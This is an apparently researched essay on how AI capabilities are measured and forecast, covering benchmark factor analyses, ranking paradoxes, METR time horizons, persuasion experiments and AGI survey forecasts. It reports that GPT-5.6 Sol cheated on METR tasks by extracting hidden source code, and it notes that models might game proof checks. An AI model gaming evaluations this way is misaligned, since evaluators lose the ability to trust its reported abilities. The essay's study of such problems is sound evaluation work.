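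In later analyses, a single factor was more prominent. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a factor on which every test had a substantial loading, which is roughly the correlation between the test and the factor. The average loading was 0.81, and the factor explained 65.6% of the total variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* 90% for 19 models on five.

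| Analysis | Models | Tests | Explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | HELM tasks | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the equivalent figure is typically 40% to 60%. The 90% for models does not show that machines have more general intelligence than we do. It comes from five tests and from models that range from Llama 2, which scored lowest, to reasoning models released a year or more later. A wide range of ability makes scores on different tests look more closely related, and psychologists usually test people who differ much less than these models do.

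### Why scores rise together

Suppose we test every child in a primary school and measure their feet. The older children will have bigger feet, know more words and do harder sums, so a factor analysis would find a general factor on which shoe size has a high loading, even though big feet don't help with arithmetic.

Language models also improve at most things from one generation to the next, for reasons that may have little to do with how their abilities are connected. Later models are often bigger, and developers train them on more text with better methods. Competing models learn from much the same internet text, and developers know which benchmarks journalists and customers will look at. In the 29-model study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models scored higher on their general factor, though with diminishing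 returns. They doubted that the factor should be called "intelligence" and suggested "achievement", a term psychologists use for what somebody has learned.

In the school example, we could check whether age explains the correlations by comparing children of the same age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does something similar by subtracting the part of each score that the model's release date predicts. Release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. After the subtraction, all ten correlations between the five tests are still positive, and the largest factor explains 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before. So release date doesn't fully explain the correlations, but model size may still explain much of them, because companies release big and small models in the same month.

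The same paper argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers specialise. On four tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The second group contains only four models, which the paper concedes is too few to confirm the change. We would also expect a decline as tests saturate, because when every model scores about 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise.

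The paper's other evidence is weaker still. After removing the general factor from the scores on five tests, it finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. But the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. Once we subtract what the tests have in common, a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. If all five tests contribute about equally to the factor, as they do here, the remaining correlations must average roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. They are competition maths with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

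Someone who only wants to track progress can say that it doesn't matter why abilities improve together. If bigger models are better at everything, a number that summarises the improvement is useful even if no single ability lies behind it. But the cause does matter for the reply to step 4 of the objection, because the reply claims that work on specific abilities advances general ability. If scale is the common cause, a company that trains a model to do more maths may get a model that is better at maths and no better at law. The training experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues are much better evidence on this than correlations are, and their results were mixed.

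### Rising together and being ahead everywhere

A general factor also doesn't show how models compare with people. Suppose three models, released a year apart, take a test of legal knowledge and a test of reading the time from pictures of clocks.

| | Law | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 60 | 5 |
| 2025 model | 75 | 10 |
| 2026 model | 90 | 15 |
| Typical person | 70 | 90 |

The models' scores on the two tests have a correlation of exactly 1, so one factor explains 100% of the variation. Yet the newest model beats the person by 20 points at law and loses by 75 at telling the time, where models would need another 15 years to catch up at the present rate. Factor analysis removes the information about how the models compare with the person at the start, by subtracting the models' average on each test and dividing by their standard deviation to put every test on a common scale.

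An ability that no model has doesn't appear in the analysis. If every model gets 0 on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with scores on other tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both got 0 for long-term memory storage under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. We could find a very strong general factor across a hundred benchmarks even if none of the models could store long-term memories.

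So the factor analyses and the Epoch index are good evidence that models are improving overall, but not that any model is better than people in every area.

### Rankings that go round in circles

We can compare two models without arguing about scales by counting the one that wins on most benchmarks as better. This method can fail for three models, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| | Maths | Programming | Law |
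|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Birch | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Cedar | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Alder beats Birch at maths and law, Birch beats Cedar at maths and programming, and Cedar beats Alder at programming and law. Each model loses to another on two of the three benchmarks, so there is no best model. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can form a cycle like this.

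The problem also affects definitions of AI that is better than humans at "most" tasks. Suppose that Cedar is a person, Birch is a machine that beats Cedar at most tasks, and Alder, Birch's successor, beats Birch at most tasks. A company might reasonably announce progress both times. But Cedar beats Alder at most tasks, so the company has replaced a machine that meets the definition with one that doesn't.

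Ranking models by their average scores cannot produce a cycle, because each average is a single number. All three models average 80 here. But averages depend on how far apart the scores are, which depends on how hard the test's writers made the questions. If a harder programming test gave Birch 60, Cedar 30 and Alder 0, their order on every benchmark would stay the same, but Birch would now lead with an average of 70, followed by Cedar with about 63 and Alder with about 57.

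We could ignore the sizes of the gaps and award points for places instead, as some sports do, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Suppose Oak beats Pine at maths and law, and Pine beats Oak at programming. Oak wins by 8 points to 7. Then two other companies release models that come third and fourth at maths and law, but second and third at programming, where Oak is now last. Oak now gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and Pine still gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Pine has overtaken Oak although neither model has changed.

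The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on rankings avoids all of these faults. Suppose we want to combine the benchmark rankings of at least three models. We want a rule that always produces an overall ranking, puts one model above another whenever every benchmark does, and compares any two models without considering the rest. Arrow's theorem implies that any such rule must let one benchmark decide every comparison in which it doesn't rank the models as equal. The theorem doesn't apply to the Epoch index, which uses the scores themselves, but the index relies on the assumption that one dimension underlies them.

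The theorem is not a problem when one system dominates another, because all of these rules then rank the dominant system higher. The paradoxes arise when different benchmarks favour different systems, as they usually do for current AI.

### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the conditions of the test. The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of grid puzzles. The third, released in March 2026, puts a system in small interactive environments where it has to work out for itself what to do. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says people can solve all the environments. The best AI at release scored below 1%, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

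When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize reported both that score and a score of 62.7%. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. This 37-point difference is larger than the gap of about 32 points between Astra and Opus 5 on the standard harness.

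Both scores are legitimate. If we want to compare models, we should give them the same harness. If we want to know what an AI product can do, it seems unfair to remove part of it, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems. But only one of the two Astra systems has reached the human level on ARC-AGI-3, so a threshold for this benchmark has to specify the harness.

Indices vary in the same way. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index and revises its contents from time to time. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on 7 September 2026, the day the index moved to version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, lists the same model at about 57. Astra was already on sale in September, so its score presumably rose because the company changed the tests or how it ran them.

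The two indices also disagree about order. Under Epoch AI's new method there is a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, as Bogaart and colleagues report, while Artificial Analysis puts Opus 5.5 two points ahead. Epoch AI gives Astra a 99% probability of beating Claude Fable 5.1, which had been ahead of it in software engineering. These probabilities cover the uncertainty that remains once we accept Epoch AI's benchmarks and its formula. They don't cover the uncertainty about whether those are the right benchmarks, which is what the critics are worried about. (Both indices do put Claude Fable 5.2 first.)

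OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by a third measure, perplexity, which is a version of the prediction error that developers minimise in pretraining. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between five equally likely ones. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On the Epoch index, by contrast, OpenAI's models had gained more than 24 points by the time of GPT-5.

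The most likely explanation, which thezvi gives, is that most of the progress in those years came from training after pretraining, which perplexity doesn't measure well. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. So it is probably the worse guide to what a model can do. Still, if general ability were one quantity that had been rising all along, we might have expected two serious attempts to measure it to both show a rise between 2023 and 2025.

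### Faulty tests

Some benchmarks contain errors. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix real faults in published software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 of these problems, and companies widely quoted their results on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. It said the benchmark no longer usefully measured programming ability, and in September Epoch AI labelled it "Flawed".

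That makes at least 82 faulty problems out of 500. OpenAI's sample was drawn from problems that models had failed, so the proportion in the whole set is probably lower. But a programmer who fixed every bug correctly might still score only about 84%. A model that scored much higher might have memorized the solutions that the hidden tests expect. Faulty problems lower scores and memorization raises them, so we can't correct for both by subtracting a few points.

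A combined index reduces the effect of any single bad benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the component benchmarks carry over into their index, and suggest giving more weight to the benchmarks we trust. That helps when the errors are unrelated. But if models have seen the answers to many benchmarks in training, all those scores rise together, and the increase would look like general ability in a factor analysis.

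### What makes a benchmark general?

A benchmark without any errors may still measure less than its name suggests. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues (2021) criticise treating a few popular tests as measures of progress towards general ability. Their title alludes to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. After passing through rooms for various sorts of things, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

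Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark is always a particular set of data with a particular scoring rule, adopted by a research community for particular reasons. Researchers adopted the common framework behind benchmarks in the 1980s, after a critic complained that the field was impressed by glamorous theories rather than actual performance. Historically, benchmarks showed how well a method worked for some practical purpose. A test of whether a program can label photographs does this well, but having a million photographs doesn't make it a test of vision in general.

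This is the problem of construct validity again, and adding more tests doesn't automatically solve it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a strong common factor in its factor analysis, but says this also exposes a limitation, since many benchmarks measure the same thing. If ten tests all consist of hard questions with short written answers, the factor they share may be skill at answering hard questions in writing. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in its index, but Ho and colleagues think their own selection leaned towards maths and reasoning.

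Later critics have mostly extended the argument to how people use benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that adopts Raji and colleagues' definition, points out that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model, because they are cheap and quick to run. This makes benchmarks useful to developers, but it also gives them many chances to adjust the model to the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed to resist such adjustment. They say such efforts to broaden AI research end up as "yet another benchmark" for companies to top, with extra publicity.

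If an index measures a general factor, it should also predict results on new tests that are unlike the old ones. Artificial Analysis has a new test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the company's Intelligence Index, scored 75, while GPT-6.2 Sol, a much cheaper model with an index score of only 57, scored 78. The gap is small and the test is still a preview, but so far the index has not predicted which of these two models scores higher.

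## Can ability above the human level be measured?

In most of the tests described so far, people write the questions, decide which answers are right, and supply the scores that a machine has to beat. This works well when the machine is worse than the people testing it, but can fail when it is better.

Suppose a panel of doctors diagnoses 100 difficult cases and gets 90 of them right. If the panel's diagnoses are used as the answer key, an AI system that diagnoses all 100 cases correctly will score 90%. A junior doctor who trained under the panel and gives the same diagnoses, including the ten wrong ones, will score 100%. The scores won't show that the AI is better, because its correct answers on the ten cases the panel got wrong are counted as errors.

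To measure superhuman ability, researchers need a scoring method that doesn't rely on a human marker who knows the answer. They have tried contests, problems whose solutions a program can check, comparisons with human working time, and searches for contradictions.

### Contests

A spectator doesn't have to understand a chess move to see who won the game. Chess organisations turn wins, draws and losses into ratings with a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings:

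E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here E is player A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. If A is rated 3,200 and B is rated 2,800, the exponent is −1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Players gain rating points when they score higher than the formula predicts and lose points when they score lower. The Epoch index uses a curve of the same shape, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

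Ratings have no maximum, so they can continue far above the best human. If the best human is rated 2,800, a program that scores 91% against her is rated about 3,200. A second program that scores 91% against the first is rated about 3,600. The rating formula predicts that the second program would score 99% against the human, although they have never played. The first program is useful because the second might win every game of a 50-game match against the human, and a perfect score doesn't show how large the gap is.

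This calculation assumes that success against machines carries over to people, and that results don't form a cycle like those of Alder, Birch and Cedar. It also needs rules that determine who has won. Few abilities come with such rules, but researchers can sometimes supply them.

### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI and people compete at persuasion. The group, which includes researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first released its results in June 2026. Members of the public rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

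| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's estimated effect was larger than that of any of the 275 debaters and members of the public.

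In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity. This is about as good a case of superhuman performance as any found outside games, and nobody had to judge whose arguments were better.

It is less clear what the AI is better at. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The AI's speed is relevant to worries about election campaigns, because real campaigns could use it. The tie is probably better evidence of whether AI understands people better than a champion debater does.

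Winning an argument is also different from being right. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much it persuaded people than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. This is a problem for any test in which people grade an AI's arguments by reading them.

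The AI's lead also depends on when we measure it. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Problems that nobody has solved

In mathematics, a solution can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark includes a set of research-level problems called Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score could only show that an AI had matched their combined knowledge.

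*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, therefore uses problems with no known answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Some are easy to state. For example, what is the fewest colours we need to colour every point on an infinite flat sheet so that no two points exactly one inch apart have the same colour? Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but not which.

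An AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. A program then checks every step, so nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is correct. The program also confirms that the AI has proved the original statement, because an AI might otherwise change a definition or prove an easier statement that looks similar. This checking takes few resources compared with human marking. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, which needed thirty expert referees to review 39 written submissions and would have to repeat the work for each new system.

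Each of the five AIs had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled 2, and the other four models settled none. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, but this didn't count because it cost $405, which was over budget. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised its total to 5 and cost more than $220,000 in computing. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by somebody by 29 October, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

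Astra scored 2 out of 68, while the score for all of humanity in August was 0. Mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to settle the two conjectures that Astra settled, so on those two it exceeded human ability under even the strictest choice of comparison group.

However, the human score was 0 because Bloom left out every problem that people had already solved. Astra would also score 0 on a list of problems that people have solved and it hasn't. Each success is good evidence about one problem, but we can't infer from the percentage whether Astra or humanity is better at mathematics. We also need to know how hard people had tried to solve each problem. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and had simple solutions nobody had looked for, which is why he chose mostly famous ones.

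People still do part of the marking, including judging whether a question was worth asking, which Lean can't check. When OpenAI announced ten new results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to grade the significance of the open problems in a related collection (*About FrontierMath*). Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark tests the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

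### Measuring in human hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system is expected to complete half the time.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, an expert or a researcher estimates how long it would take. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. In a March post about its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which we can write without logarithms as:

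p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the system's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the system's 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.
- β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A program finds the h and β that best match each system's results. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the system should complete 80% of tasks that take people two hours and 20% of tasks that take them 32 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

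A long time horizon doesn't show that a system exceeds people, even though a scale in hours has no maximum. A system with a 12-hour horizon fails about half the tasks of that length, and METR chose or timed those tasks on the assumption that a professional could complete them. METR's professionals also start with little background, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

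The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

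### When the tasks run out

To find where a system's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the system fails, but it has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Only 5 take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's margin of uncertainty ran from 5 hours to 66. A system could also get a lower score by doing better. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the extra successes would have made the fitted curve steeper, so that it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

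METR now describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
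|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The obvious solution is to write longer tasks, but someone has to find out how long they take a person. For a six-month task, either a professional spends six months doing it or someone estimates the time, and METR finds that about one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than four. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff doubts that colleagues can create suitable software tasks quickly enough. When the post was written, AI agents had already built imperfect versions of things like web browsers, which would take a person weeks or months.

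METR published new results on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

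METR also added tasks that require judgement, and AI did much worse on them. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are believable because the models did badly. If a model were better than METR's researchers at designing tests, they might still recognise that its designs were good, since recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. But they might also reject its best designs, as the panel of doctors would have rejected the AI's best diagnoses. Human markers can therefore judge more reliably that a system is below the human level than that it is above it.

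### Looking for contradictions

We can sometimes tell that a person is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a witness says he was in Leeds all evening and also says he had dinner in Paris that evening, at least one statement is false, even if we don't know where he was.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, choose a rule that any correct set of answers must obey, ask an AI model several related questions, and check whether its answers break the rule. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of boards that amounted to the same position. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, but a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his criminal record.

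Checks like these can also show the minimum size of a model's error. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a minister will resign by June and a 50% chance that she will resign by December. If she resigns by June, she has also resigned by December, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Whatever the correct probabilities are, the model's two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

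This works no matter how far the model's ability exceeds ours, as long as we understand the rule. The chess program may well have been much stronger than any human player, and Fluri and colleagues could still show that it had made a mistake.

Consistency checks can find faults in a superhuman model, but they can't show that it is superhuman, because a model can pass every check and still be wrong. A judge who refuses bail to everybody, for example, never contradicts himself. Even if a model contradicted itself less often than people do, that wouldn't show it was better than them, because a developer could train it to give consistent answers without making them more accurate.

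A consistency check also needs a rule that people accept. Nobody disputes that equivalent chess positions should get the same evaluation. Most people would agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a defendant get bail. "Treat similar cases alike" is a more useful rule for judges, but judges disagree about which cases are similar.

### Judgement and real-world results

Many important decisions have no rules for winning, no proof to check and no program that can grade them. Suppose a government has to decide how much to spend protecting a stretch of coast that may be under water in 150 years. Having an AI and a human expert debate the question in front of an audience would test persuasion. If we timed how long the expert takes to write a plan, we would still have to judge whether the AI's plan was any good. A consistency check might catch the AI using two different estimates of the sea level,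 but it wouldn't show whether the plan was sensible.

The same problem arises in more ordinary work. Lee observes that even after somebody has finished a task, people may disagree about whether it was done well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for value judgements.

A natural way to measure ability above the human level is to wait for real-world results. If an AI has better commercial judgement than any human manager, the companies it advises should make more money. The great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to design a test. Real-world results can also correct the tests we have. For example, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in messy everyday work than METR's benchmark suggests.

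Results are a good measure when decisions are common and their effects appear quickly. A bank could let an AI decide on half its loan applications, chosen at random, let its staff decide on the rest, and compare the losses after a few years. The comparison would work even if nobody understood the AI's reasons.

Rare and slow decisions are much harder to evaluate. If an adviser picks the better of two options 60% of the time, we would need to see about 100 decisions to be reasonably confident that she does better than chance. A country doesn't make 100 decisions about its coastline, and nobody alive now will see how the first one turns out. We also see only the outcome of the choice people made, so we have to guess what would have happened otherwise. If an AI helps us with that guess, we face the problem Hackenburg and colleagues found, because a persuasive system might convince us that its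 advice had worked.

Real-world results will therefore show some kinds of superhuman judgement but not others. They are least useful for long-run questions, where better judgement might matter most.

### Nothing to measure?

An ability may be real even if nobody can measure it, just as there is an exact number of ants alive at noon even though nobody can count them. One system may already give better advice about coastlines than another, even if it takes 150 years to find out.

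Some questions, though, may have no factual answer. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate both difficulties. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours is so wide because METR had too few results on long tasks, and more tasks would narrow it. But the choice between 11.3 hours and 270 depends on whether finding the hidden answer counts as completing the task. More data can't settle that, so METR had to decide what it meant by ability before it could measure it.

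This problem is deeper for judgements about values. Suppose a town is considering a reservoir that would flood a village. An AI might predict better than any engineer how much water the town will need and where the villagers would go, and somebody can eventually check those predictions. But the town must also decide how much a 400-year-old village matters compared with a reliable water supply, and people who agreed about every prediction could still disagree about that.

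Some philosophers think that questions of value have correct answers that everyone could get wrong. If so, an AI might be better than us at finding them, but we would have great difficulty confirming that it was. Others think that the answers depend on the values of the people who ask. On that view, "better than humans at deciding what matters" has no meaning until somebody says whose values to use. A developer could then test whether an AI predicts what a group would want after careful thought, but deciding whether the group should get its way is a different ability.

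Some answers can be clearly worse than others even when there is no single correct answer. An adviser who forgot that people lived in the village would give bad advice by almost anybody's values. So an AI could be better than people at noticing what is relevant, working out consequences and avoiding contradictions, even if there were no fact about whether its final choice was better than ours.

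## How can anyone forecast or declare an achievement that has no agreed definition?

Forecasters often name a year by which AI will do better than people at everything. Nobody can judge whether such a forecast was right until someone decides what would count as reaching that point. Surveys of AI researchers show how much the predicted year depends on the way the question describes the achievement.

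### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to two similar questions from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the autumn of 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being allowed on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people would adopt.

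The forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task, but not until 2116 for every occupation. Each respondent gave three years with a probability for each. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The two dates are when the average curves reach 50%, not the median answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging both require judgement, so another analyst could get different years from the same answers.

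An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do everything a nurse does, better and more cheaply, can presumably do the nurse's job. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. A forecast that puts full automation 69 years later fails the kind of consistency check that Fluri and colleagues ran on AI models.

The gap has appeared in every survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which respondents predicted that full automation was 122 years away. AI Impacts conducted the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results.

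| Survey taken | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or taken "automation" to mean that machines had actually replaced people. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a particular job may bring its difficulties to mind. (The most popular category for the last jobs to go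 was computing and mathematics, which is the respondents' own.)

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years.

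Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years closer. In the 2024 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 56 years later. Changing the description of what looks like the same event therefore shifted the forecast about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI.

Respondents seem not to have noticed how far apart they were, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would call an illusion of consensus. Their individual 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence varied widely, but when Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its date, only 10% said "a lot".

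### Differences of wording and differences of belief

Two forecasters who give different years for an achievement may define it differently, or they may expect different things to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters, tries to reduce disagreement over meaning with a detailed definition. Its spring 2026 results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

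| | AI Impacts, every task | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All of them | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Compared with | Human workers | Professionals at the 90th percentile in 2025 |
| Cost | Lower than a person's | Up to five times a person's |
| Availability | Feasible for a developer | On sale |
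| Who decides | Not specified | A majority of the panel |
| 50% date | 2042 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's standard is easier in most respects, since it leaves out physical work, allows failures on a tenth of tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. Yet its date, 2050, is later. The difference is larger than it looks, because that date assumes a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Someone with exactly the median answers would put the overall chance of agreement at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065, so it would reach 50% around 2057.

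The easier standard has the later date, which the wording can't easily explain, so the two groups of respondents probably have different beliefs. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish machine learning research, while the institute's panel also includes economists and policy researchers. Its "superforecasters", people with good records at predicting other events, gave 2047.

The best way to find a difference of belief is to ask a question that leaves little room for interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites one from the institute's 2025 survey, which asked whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, a disagreement that a better definition would not resolve.

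Narrow questions also let forecasters find out that they were wrong. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra settled two open Erdős conjectures. If a top journal would accept either proof, the forecast was much too cautious. The institute's panel got feedback even sooner. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

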